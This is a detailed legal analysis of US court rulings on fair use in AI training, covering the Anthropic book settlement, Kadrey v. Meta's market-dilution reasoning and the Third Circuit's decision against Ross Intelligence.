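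Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It can keep its models and its scanned books. It also stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the company using pirated copies to train Claude, which Anthropic's statement appears to contradict. But the statement does not mention Books3 or models that Anthropic never released, and it was never tested at trial.

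### Objections

The court received 54 objections or comments. Many objectors thought the payment was too low because the law allows up to $150,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. Others, including several Italian publishers and authors who had not registered their work, wanted more books on the list. She overruled them because the settlement does not release their claims, so they can still sue. Her answer is fair as far as the release goes, but being able to sue may not help them much in practice. Owners who missed the registration deadlines generally cannot claim statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss.

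Some authors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources in Claude's answers or stop training on scanned books, but the judge said these requests went beyond the settlement. One objector complained that the release was too narrow because it covered only past conduct, but the judge thought this helped the class. In 2011, another judge had rejected a proposed Google Books settlement because it would have released future claims. That settlement offered at most about a tenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay per book.

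Other objectors said the notice steered people towards filing claims and did not explain what they were giving up. Martínez-Olguín pointed out that the court had reviewed the notice's wording several times and that notices had reached potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the works.

The split with publishers has caused some of the strongest resentment. Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, calculates in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that Bloomsbury could receive about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles. Authors complained there that publishers were profiting from work they had not written. But publishers often own the reproduction right that Anthropic infringed, so it would have been hard to leave them out of the class. In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors also said the payment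 was small compared with the continuing threat they saw from AI companies.

### Owners who opted out

Only 350 owners, with 1,802 works between them, validly opted out on time. Even if they all won the maximum statutory damages, Anthropic would owe them about $270 million. By opting out, these owners gave up a nearly certain payment of about $3,100 per work for the chance of a much larger one, and kept their claims about past training.

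A group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out has filed a set of joined lawsuits, according to Writer Beware. The group includes the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, who both missed the opt-out deadline. Judge Martínez-Olguín excused them because Castells had never received the notice, and Esquivel had had a stroke and could not understand the notice in English. The judge rejected the other late requests.

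Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) also mentions separate suits by Carreyrou and by Chicken Soup for the Soul, and says the approval may prompt more suits. Alsup's fair use ruling does not bind these plaintiffs because he issued it before certifying the class.

### The ruling's standing as precedent

No appeal challenges the fair use ruling. Class counsel reported in September that no class member had appealed in time, and that the two pending appeals came from law firms seeking a share of the fees. One objector, Stacy Werner, had mailed a request to appeal after the deadline. Writer Beware says Werner's complaints are about unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees, so they would not raise fair use at the Ninth Circuit either. Anthropic and class counsel agree that the settlement is in effect.

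The settlement left Alsup's ruling in place and ended the chance that a higher court would review it in this case. This suits Anthropic, because the authors can no longer seek to reverse the part about training. The company's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told the Associated Press that the ruling was a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". That overstates the authority of a trial judge's decision, which other judges need not follow.

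Anthropic acknowledged this limit in July 2025, when it cited Chhabria's decision in its favour but conceded that the decision was "not binding on this Court". Judges in the opt-out cases may likewise follow Alsup on training, the pirated library, both or neither. A Ninth Circuit decision in another case would override his reasoning wherever the two conflicted.

The $1.5 billion settlement adds no legal authority to Judge Alsup's conclusions about the pirated library, because the parties settled without a court deciding whether Anthropic was liable.

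## Kadrey v. Meta: fair use again, for different reasons

On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a very similar case. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and using them to train its Llama language models. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria held that the training was fair use.

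Both judges found fair use, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted, but for different reasons. People often report that they reached opposite results, an understandable mistake because Chhabria began by writing that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one. His decision affects only those thirteen authors.

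| Question | Alsup on Anthropic | Chhabria on Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | No | No |
| Does competition from AI-written books count as harm? | No | Yes, but these authors had no real evidence of it |
| Were the downloads from pirate sites fair use? | Not for a permanent general library | Yes, because they served training |
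| Was training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on this evidence |

### How Meta got the books

Meta trained its first two Llama models partly on Books3. In October 2022 it downloaded LibGen to test whether its books would improve Llama, and planned to license them or similar books if they did. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and only one publisher quoted a price.

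In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on the LibGen files. It abandoned licensing talks with certain publishers after finding that LibGen already contained most of the books they could have licensed. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines LibGen, Z-Library and other pirate collections. Altogether, Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

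Meta lets the public download its models, so it could not rely on a filter as Anthropic does. Instead, it gave Llama extra training to stop it from reproducing protected text. Experts for both sides designed prompts to extract passages, and neither side got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books.

### A transformative use that could still be unfair

Chhabria called Meta's purpose "highly transformative". People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, but use Llama to edit emails, translate text and do many other tasks. Several of the authors testified that they used language models themselves, for example to find recipes or get tax advice.

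He reached this conclusion without comparing Llama to a human reader. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model trains on a book for the same purpose as a person reads it, but Chhabria replied that people do not read by guessing missing words billions or trillions of times. He also thought Meta had done more than a professor who copies a book for one student, because anyone can use Llama to create new work. The scale of what a model can produce helped Meta here, but counted against the company when he turned to market harm.

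Unlike Alsup, Chhabria considered the developer's commercial motive when he ruled on training. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He thought this was relevant, but not enough to turn the first factor against Meta, because the use was so transformative.

On the second factor, Meta argued that, like the defendants in *Sega* and *Connectix*, it had copied only to get at functional information. Chhabria disagreed because a model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express their ideas. He wrote that Google's book search would work just as well on books full of gibberish, but Llama needs good writing. He gave the second factor little weight overall, although this finding became important later. On the third factor, he accepted that Meta had reason to copy whole books, because more good text makes a better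 model.

Chhabria considered the fourth factor the most important, and thought even a highly transformative use could fail because of it. The authors argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this for much the same reason as Alsup, and cited *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), a Ninth Circuit decision about a school choir. That decision binds trial judges in California, so critics who want them to count lost licence fees must first explain why it does not apply. The authors also argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but this failed because it could reproduce no more than 50 words, too few to replace a book.

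### How market dilution works

Chhabria thought authors had a far more promising argument based on a third kind of harm, which he called market dilution. This happens when AI output floods the market with competing works, even if none of them copies the original.

Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, which makes it better at writing long, coherent fiction. People then use the model to produce romance novels in a tiny fraction of the time a writer would need, and sell them cheaply or give them away. None of these novels is similar enough to an existing book to infringe copyright. But some readers buy them instead of novels by human authors, and other readers never notice the human authors because online shops are so full. The authors earn less, and fewer people bother to write romance novels.

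Chhabria said that loss counts only to the extent that it exceeds what language models would cause if they were not trained on copyrighted books. If models trained on out-of-copyright books would take a tenth of romance sales, and models trained on copyrighted books would take a quarter, the harm from the copying is the difference. He expected a difference in most cases, because Meta's own documents and witnesses had stressed how much books improve a model.

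He did not think all writers were equally exposed:

- **News articles, images and practical guides**, such as gardening books, seemed especially vulnerable. Readers of news want clear and accurate information, and may not care much who or what wrote it.
- **Typical romance and spy novels** could lose many sales, as could lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson.
- **Memoirs** were harder to assess, because people read them for their authors.
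- **Famous books and authors** seemed fairly safe. He mentioned *The Catcher in the Rye*, Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* and Agatha Christie, but worried that nobody would notice the next Agatha Christie.

Most of the thirteen authors were well-known novelists, so by Chhabria's reasoning they were among the writers least likely to be harmed by dilution.

Later experiments suggest that fame may protect authors less than Judge Chhabria thought. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the imitation study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, calls his view of well-known authors speculation. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) argues that if readers enjoy AI imitations of distinctive writers, every author could face serious competition. But the strongest imitations came from models that, unlike Llama, were trained further on a single author's work, and readers'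 preferences for short passages don't show which books they would buy.

### What the authors would have had to prove

Chhabria listed four questions the authors had left unanswered. Could Llama write such books, now or soon? Did the AI-written books already on sale compete with these particular authors' books? How much did that competition reduce their sales? And how much smaller would the threat be if developers could not train on copyrighted books?

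The authors suing Meta had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment, though one of their experts had briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Chhabria himself repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market. Bartz and the other authors suing Anthropic had argued from the start that it could.

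Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. The evidence was limited because it covered only a short period after the release and could not rule out later harm. Chhabria acknowledged these limits and agreed that Meta had the burden of proving fair use. But he held that once Meta had offered evidence, the authors had to answer it with evidence of their own.

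The authors replied that harm was obvious, as the Second Circuit had found in *Hachette*. Chhabria thought that case was much simpler, because the Internet Archive gave readers the same books for free. To find harm from Llama, he would have had to assume that it could write competing books, that people would use it to do so, that readers would choose those books over human-written ones and over these authors' books in particular, and that copyrighted training material made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. Each step is plausible, but the authors had not proved any of them. He admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

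The standard he set for future cases does not seem very high. He wrote that any evidence a jury could use to find dilution would have been enough to send the fourth factor to trial. Sales figures by genre would help, as would tests of what a model can write. The effect of the copying itself is harder to measure, because an author cannot retrain Llama without books and compare the results. But developers such as Anthropic do run such comparisons, and authors in other cases could ask for the records.

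Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to win often. He thought developers would then pay for licences, and he called the idea that this would stop AI development "nonsense". He allowed some exceptions, such as a case about a model built for medical research or national security, or a claim by an author whose books face no real competition from AI.

### The Copyright Office's view and the objections

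The US Copyright Office had endorsed the idea of market dilution in its May 2025 report on AI training. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the Office recognised that copying works for training may harm their market by enabling a flood of competing works. The Office called this "uncharted territory", but concluded that the wording of the fourth factor and the concerns behind the Copyright Act justified considering it. The report does not bind the courts, and Chhabria reached a similar view without citing it.

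Meta argued that a model's output matters under the fourth factor only if it infringes someone's copyright, as did a group of law professors and Matthew Sag in an article. The Supreme Court has said that the only relevant harm is market substitution, which they took to mean substitution by copies or close imitations. Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution", since a reader who buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted the first for the second.

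Chhabria's answer makes economic sense, but it conflicts with the limits of copyright protection. Nobody owns the romance genre or the life of Lyndon Johnson, so a biographer has no claim against ten other people who write about Johnson. If courts count dilution, the biographer can cite competition from non-infringing books against the company that trained the model. His justification is that the company copied the biographer's book to make that competition possible, whereas the ten other writers did not have to copy anything.

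Meta also relied on *Sega* and *Connectix*, where the Ninth Circuit accepted competition from new products as legitimate. Chhabria answered with his finding on the second factor. The companies in those cases had not benefited from the creative expression in the software they copied, but Llama writes better because of the expression in books. This difference is real, but if the Ninth Circuit decided that models learn only facts about language, Chhabria would lose most of his answer to those cases.

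Chhabria addressed the objection that no court had ever found against a copier because of dilution. He replied that the earlier cases had involved one new work at a time, or a tool such as Google's that only led people to existing works. A single similar novel does too little harm to matter, but a language model can generate millions of works. He thought judges should take account of a new technology instead of applying old cases mechanically.

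Chhabria's approach is also difficult to apply in practice, because a company trains a model on millions of books at once, but the training could be fair use of one book and infringe the copyright in another, depending on how each one sells. In March 2026 he wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* that training claims would probably have to be decided individually for this reason. That would make a class action over training much harder to organise than the one over Anthropic's pirated files. This is a serious problem for little-known writers, who are most at risk from dilution and can least afford expert evidence.

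Meta would have won whether or not dilution counts, so what Chhabria wrote about it is arguably dictum, though it may still persuade other judges.

### The comparison with schoolchildren

Chhabria criticised Alsup by name for "brushing aside" market harm by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. He wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought the comparison did not justify neglecting market harm, which he considered the most important fair use factor.

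The best reply is that Alsup was describing a kind of harm, which stays the same kind whatever its size. If a school photocopied novels for its writing classes without permission, a court would count the sales the novelists lost because the school did not buy their books. It would be strange to add the sales they lost twenty years later to novels by former pupils, however many pupils became successful writers. If the law ignores that competition because it is lawful, it should also ignore lawful competition from AI.

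A possible answer in Chhabria's opinion is that courts have ignored such competition only because it was usually small. Under the fourth factor, courts consider whether widespread copying of the same sort would have a "substantially adverse impact" on the market, which is a question of degree. Both explanations fit the earlier cases, because no court had considered a copier that could produce so many competing works.

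Chhabria was right that the schoolchildren comparison is a poor prediction of what AI will do to authors' incomes, but the legal principle behind it does not depend on the number of competitors. A stronger criticism of Alsup is that he took this principle from *Sega* while assuming that Anthropic wanted the books for their expression. On Chhabria's reading, *Sega* does not protect a competitor that benefits from the expression it copies.

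### Two approaches to pirated books

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading a book and training on it are different uses. But in his view, a court must consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose, so if training was highly transformative, downloading books for training was transformative too. He cited the Google Books case for this, as Anthropic had done, and noted that Alsup had taken the opposite view.

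Judge Chhabria also rejected the argument that piracy can never be fair use. Calling a download piracy assumes it was unlawful, which is what the judge has to decide. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a pirate site to write an article about pirate sites, and thought this would almost certainly be fair use. The example is easy, as he partly admitted, because the researcher is less able than Meta was to get the material elsewhere. Alsup's remark that pirating an available book is inherently infringing was about companies that could have bought what they took.

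Chhabria thought the source of the books could still matter if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, or had encouraged other people to use them, but the authors had no evidence of either. They also argued that Meta had avoided buying their books. Alsup counted each pirated copy as a lost sale, but Chhabria thought a few lost sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative purpose. He did not discuss Alsup's main concern, which was what would happen if everyone with a transformative purpose could take books for free.

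Part of the disagreement comes from the evidence. Alsup had evidence that Anthropic kept books it would never train on. The authors suing Meta claimed that it had also downloaded copies it never used, but they relied on an employee who did not know whether it had. Two other employees said they were not aware of any copies that Meta had not used for training or related experiments. Chhabria added that, under *Connectix*, surplus copies would not have defeated Meta's fair use defence.

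A later judge could therefore accept both results, holding that downloading books only to train a model is fair use and that keeping them permanently in a general library is not. The two approaches conflict if a company pirates a book it could have bought, trains on it and deletes it. Chhabria would probably find fair use unless the author proved serious market harm, whereas Alsup's remark about piracy suggests he would reject that defense.

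### The remaining claims and the delayed appeal

Chhabria's ruling did not end the case. The authors also say that Meta distributed their books while downloading files with BitTorrent, which is normally set up to upload pieces of a file to other users while still downloading the rest. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download was complete, but apparently not during it. Meta replied that even if it had uploaded some files, they did not necessarily include the authors' books.

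In March 2026, Chhabria reluctantly let the authors add a claim for contributory infringement, alleging that Meta's uploads helped other people infringe. He said their lawyers had no excuse for not making it in 2024, and had apparently thought of it only after seeing a similar lawsuit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. He allowed it mainly to protect other authors, who might lose the chance to bring the claim themselves. Meta also failed to get Entrepreneur Media's version dismissed, as MLex's *Meta fails to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's US copyright claims* (2026) reports. The claim may still be vulnerable. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026) points out that Chhabria did not discuss *Cox v. Sony*, a recent Supreme Court decision that clarified the intent such a claim requires.

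Meta now argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because BitTorrent was an efficient way to get the books and its users upload to one another by design. Chhabria reasoned that the downloads shared the purpose of training, and Meta can extend this by saying that the uploads shared the purpose of the downloads. But an upload gives a book to a stranger who may only want to read it, and Chhabria has already said that distribution needs separate treatment. The argument also fails if Meta could have turned off uploading.

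The parties have spent much of 2026 gathering evidence on that point. Publishers and authors in three related cases asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had configured their BitTorrent software, but Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to make the companies answer. He did order Meta to hand over records of the commands its staff had typed on the servers it used, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. In October he ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download LibGen or Anna's Archive, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026)).

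The schedule set in March 2026 gives the authors until 11 December to move for summary judgment on these claims and Meta until 11 January 2027 to respond (AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*). Chhabria will hear the motions on 25 February. The first trial over Meta's use of pirated books, in Entrepreneur Media's case, is due to begin on 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026)). At the end of October, Chhabria took over three more authors' suits against Meta.

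No appeals court has reviewed Chhabria's fair use ruling. In June 2026 the authors asked to appeal early, but only on the downloads. They reserved the right to challenge his decision on market dilution later, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) reports. Chhabria refused on 8 July. He called the question about downloads difficult and wrote that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", but he expected a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases before long, after which the Ninth Circuit could consider the downloads together with the other questions about training.

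## Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence: training held not fair use

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against Ross Intelligence. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Ross had copied material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to train a competing search tool. Unlike Claude, the tool found passages in court opinions and wrote no new text.

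### How Ross trained its search tool

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to solve a problem using IBM's Watson computer. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain language and get back the passages of court opinions that answered it. The opinions are not copyrighted, and Ross had about ten million of them, but it still needed examples to teach a program which passages answer which questions.

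Westlaw was full of such examples. Its editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves explained in the appeal opinion that the editors try to keep a headnote within 800 characters. They generally follow the court's language, but each headnote has to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes but not in the opinions. Ross asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

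Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Suppose a headnote stated that a landlord must return a tenant's deposit within a reasonable time. A LegalEase drafter could turn it into a question about when a landlord must return a deposit, add four to six passages from opinions, and label each one "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. LegalEase therefore borrowed the Westlaw editor's wording and judgement about which passage mattered. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its program on roughly 100,000 to 150,000 labelled passages.

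Ross's customers saw only passages from opinions. But Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes. It sued Ross in May 2020. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

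### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Judge Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit heard this case as a visiting trial judge in the District of Delaware. His September 2023 opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), ruled on five motions for summary judgment and left fair use to a jury.

Bibas wrote then that the copying was transformative if the program "only studied the language patterns in the headnotes" so that it could produce quotations from opinions, but not if Ross had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' creative drafting (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Bibas rejects fair use defense in AI training*, 2025).

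While preparing for a trial due in August 2024, Bibas decided that his first ruling had not gone far enough, so he postponed the trial and invited new motions. He opened his opinion of 11 February 2025 with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and granted most of what Thomson Reuters wanted.

He first had to decide whether Ross had copied anything protected. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions. For 2,243 of them, the questions were so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the opinions, that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. He left thousands of other headnotes for trial, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

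On fair use, Bibas no longer thought a jury needed to decide what the program had learned. He decided the first factor against Ross because it had copied the headnotes to make it easier to build a competing research tool. Ross relied on *Sega* and similar cases about copying that doesn't appear in the final product. Bibas replied that the defendants in those cases had needed to copy computer code to reach the unprotected ideas in it. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, because anyone can read a court opinion and write a question about it.

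Ross still won two factors. The headnotes were not very creative, and Ross did not show them to its customers. Bibas gave the fourth factor the most weight, and it went to Thomson Reuters. Alsup's findings four months later were different on every factor except the third:

| Factor | Bibas on Ross's copying | Alsup on Anthropic's training copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the use | Against fair use: it served a competing research tool | For fair use: "spectacularly" transformative |
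| Nature of the work | For fair use: the headnotes showed little creativity | Against: the books were expressive |
| Amount taken | For fair use: customers received no headnotes | For fair use: readers received none of the authors' text |
| Effect on the market | Against: it harmed the markets for legal research and training data | For fair use: the Act does not protect authors from the harms they alleged |

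Both judges decided the third factor by asking what reached the public, an approach they took from Leval's opinion in the Google Books case.

Bibas allowed Ross to appeal before the trial over the remaining headnotes, a procedure Anthropic later requested from Alsup. He certified two questions: whether the headnotes were original enough to be copyrighted, and whether the copying was fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) quotes him as calling both "hard under existing precedent".

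### The building codes decision

While the appeal was pending, the same court decided a fair use case that seemed to help Ross. ASTM, a private organisation, writes technical standards for materials and products. Building codes often incorporate these standards by reference, and governments adopt the codes as law. UpCodes, an online research company, published the standards in a searchable database without ASTM's permission.

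On 7 April 2026, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the Third Circuit held that UpCodes was likely to succeed with a fair use defence. The judges referred to a similar 2023 decision by an appeals court in Washington, D.C. in another case brought by ASTM, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026). UpCodes had copied ASTM's standards word for word, but the judges found its use transformative because it served the distinct purpose of publishing "only what the law is". Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* says the result also depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market.

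Three weeks later, the judges hearing Ross's appeal ordered both sides to file short briefs on how *UpCodes* affected it. At the hearing on 11 June, Ross's lawyer opened with *UpCodes*, saying it required the judges to reverse Bibas's ruling. He warned that the ruling threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026).

Ross had a reasonable argument. The company UpCodes gave the public complete copies of ASTM's standards, while Ross gave the public no headnotes. If UpCodes's use was probably fair, Ross's might look like an easier case for fair use.

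The comparison had two problems. UpCodes copied the standards because they had become part of the law, and it could not have used different words to tell readers what the law required. Headnotes are only a private company's summaries of the law, and Ross already had the opinions themselves. Thomson Reuters also had better evidence of harm than ASTM, since law firms had left Westlaw for Ross. When the judges asked, Ross conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user. Sterne Kessler thought Ross struggled to explain why that did not defeat its defence.

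*UpCodes* was also a preliminary decision about which side would probably win, whereas Bibas had granted summary judgment on a full record. *UpCodes* shows that the Third Circuit will accept verbatim copying by a business if the purpose is different enough, but it was less helpful to a company that wanted its customers to stop using the original.

### The Third Circuit's opinion

The three judges, Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove, upheld Bibas's ruling. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that LegalEase had copied the headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions, so the court had to decide only originality and fair use. The court initially sealed its reasoning.

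To be original, a work needs only a little creativity, and Montgomery-Reeves found that the undisputed evidence showed "a creative spark" in the headnotes. Ross had not argued in its briefs that Westlaw's Key Number System, which sorts opinions by legal topic, lacked originality, so the judges did not consider that question.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give someone control of the idea. Headnotes are an obvious place to raise it, since an editor who must state one point of law accurately, briefly and mostly in the judge's own language has few choices. But the 2,243 headnotes in the appeal were those that differed most clearly from the opinions, which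 suggests that their editors had some choice. The dispute has little bearing on Bartz's novels, since a story can be told in many ways.

Montgomery-Reeves summed up the fair use holding by writing that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" of Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) lists four grounds for the decision: Ross's use was highly commercial, its purpose was only minimally transformative, Ross copied a substantial amount, and the use harmed both the value of Thomson Reuters's work and its potential markets.

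The finding about purpose depends on looking beyond the training to the finished product. A lawyer clicks on a headnote to reach the relevant passage of an opinion, and Ross used headnotes to train a program to find that passage. Training a program is very different from reading a headnote, but both help a lawyer find the same thing. Anthropic had urged Alsup to judge its downloads by the product they eventually led to. That approach helps a developer whose product is very different from the works it copied, but it hurt Ross, whose product was a substitute for Westlaw.

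Bibas had said that Ross's use was not transformative, but the appeals court called it "minimally" transformative and weighed that against how commercial it was. This is close to how the Authors Guild thinks Alsup should have applied *Warhol*. A judge who followed the Third Circuit would have to weigh Anthropic's revenue, which Alsup did not do. Chhabria did weigh Meta's revenue, however, and still found fair use.

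The court weighed the amount copied more heavily against Ross than Bibas had. Bibas had excused it because customers never saw the headnotes, but according to Justia, the substantial copying was among the court's reasons for rejecting the defence. Alsup excused Anthropic's copying of whole books for much the same reason as Bibas, and that part of his reasoning becomes weaker if other courts give more weight to the amount a developer copies internally. Alsup also justified the copying by the volume of text a model needs. Ross could not rely on that argument, because LegalEase could have written its questions without the headnotes.

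### Whether Alsup's distinction survives

Alsup distinguished Bibas's ruling because Ross's program wrote nothing new and Ross competed with the company whose work it had copied. Both distinctions still hold after the appeal. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's AI was not generative, "meaning it would not create any new expression", and made competition central to the holding. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the court "went out of its way" to note that the case did not involve generative AI.

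Ross's competition with Westlaw seems to matter more than whether its AI was generative. Suppose Ross had used the same headnotes to train a program that answered each question with a short memo. The program would have been generative, but Ross would still have been using Westlaw's editorial work to take Westlaw's customers. The court's main reasons would apply with almost the same force. Alsup's first point therefore offers limited protection to a developer whose model writes new text for the same buyers as the work it was trained on.

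Claude is very different from that example. Anthropic did not build it to replace *The Lost Night*, and its users mostly want something other than a novel. The case would be harder if a legal publisher sued the developer of a general-purpose model, because answering legal questions, one of the model's many uses, competes with a research service. The Third Circuit's opinion would help the publisher much more if a judge looked at that use separately than if the judge looked at everything the model does.

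Alsup's preferred precedent, *White v. West Publishing*, is less useful. Edward White, a lawyer, sued the owners of Westlaw and LexisNexis for including his court briefs in their databases. West, which won the case in 2014, was later one of the plaintiffs against Ross. Judge Rakoff found that White had written the briefs to represent clients, while the companies had selected, coded and linked them to make a research tool. White admitted that he had lost no clients because of the databases.

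*White* and the Ross case are consistent. White did not sell legal research, so West's database could not take his customers, whereas Thomson Reuters does sell it and could lose customers to Ross's tool. In this respect Claude resembles West's database more than Ross's tool, because Anthropic used the books for a purpose that their authors do not serve. But West published the briefs and did not train anything on them, so *White* does not establish that training a model to write is fair use.

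Alsup's reasoning does conflict with Bibas's on one point, because Alsup refused to count competition from works that do not copy the authors' books. Bibas counted the effect of Ross's product on the market for legal research, as Ballard Spahr explained, even though the product contained no headnotes, only passages from opinions that anyone may publish. The Third Circuit upheld his ruling. An author could argue that if sales lost to Ross count, sales lost to novels written by Claude should count too.

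The argument has some force, but Thomson Reuters could point to customers who had moved from its product to one that Ross had designed to replace it, while the authors suing Anthropic predicted a general increase in competing books. Their claim is closer to the market dilution Chhabria described, and they still have to prove it despite the decision against Ross.

### What the ruling means for licence fees

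Bibas was more willing than Alsup to count a lost market for training data as harm. He wrote that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Ross had the burden of proof and had not shown that no such market could exist. Alsup was also willing to assume such a market, but he did not think the law protects it.

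Thomson Reuters was an unusual owner to make this claim, since it had refused Ross a licence. It lost the advantage of being the only company that could train a search tool on its headnotes, not a fee it had wanted to charge Ross. A court can recognise that commercial loss without deciding that novelists are entitled to training fees from Anthropic.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) overstates the appeal's effect on licensing, saying the court ruled that training is not fair use when a market for the data exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves's statement of the holding does not mention licences. It relies on direct competition and similar purpose, which would have been unnecessary if a licensing market were enough on its own. Justia's summary mentions harm to "potential markets", but only as one of several grounds. The phrase also comes from section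 107, which requires courts to consider the "potential market" for a work in every fair use case, whether or not anyone sells licences. Mills also calls the *Bartz* settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but the settlement resolved claims about pirated books after Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use.

The two judges' approaches to licence fees can be reconciled. Courts have ignored lost fees so that owners cannot block transformative uses, and that reason disappears when a use is barely transformative. Bibas counted the market for training data after finding that Ross's use was not transformative, while Alsup refused to count it after finding that Anthropic's was. On this view, lost licence fees would rarely decide a case by themselves, because whether they count depends on how the judge sees the purpose of the use.

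This explanation fits the results better than it fits the judges' wording. Bibas did not limit his remark about training data to uses that fail the first factor, so a copyright owner can quote it as a general rule. Alsup stated his conclusion just as broadly. A judge in California also has to follow the Ninth Circuit's *Tresóna* decision, while the Third Circuit's decision is only persuasive there. For now, authors who want a court to count lost training fees have better authority in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth.

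### Two readings of its reach

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Developers can cite that description to argue that a decision about one defunct search company has little to do with language models, while copyright owners can cite it to argue that AI companies get no special allowance for new technology.

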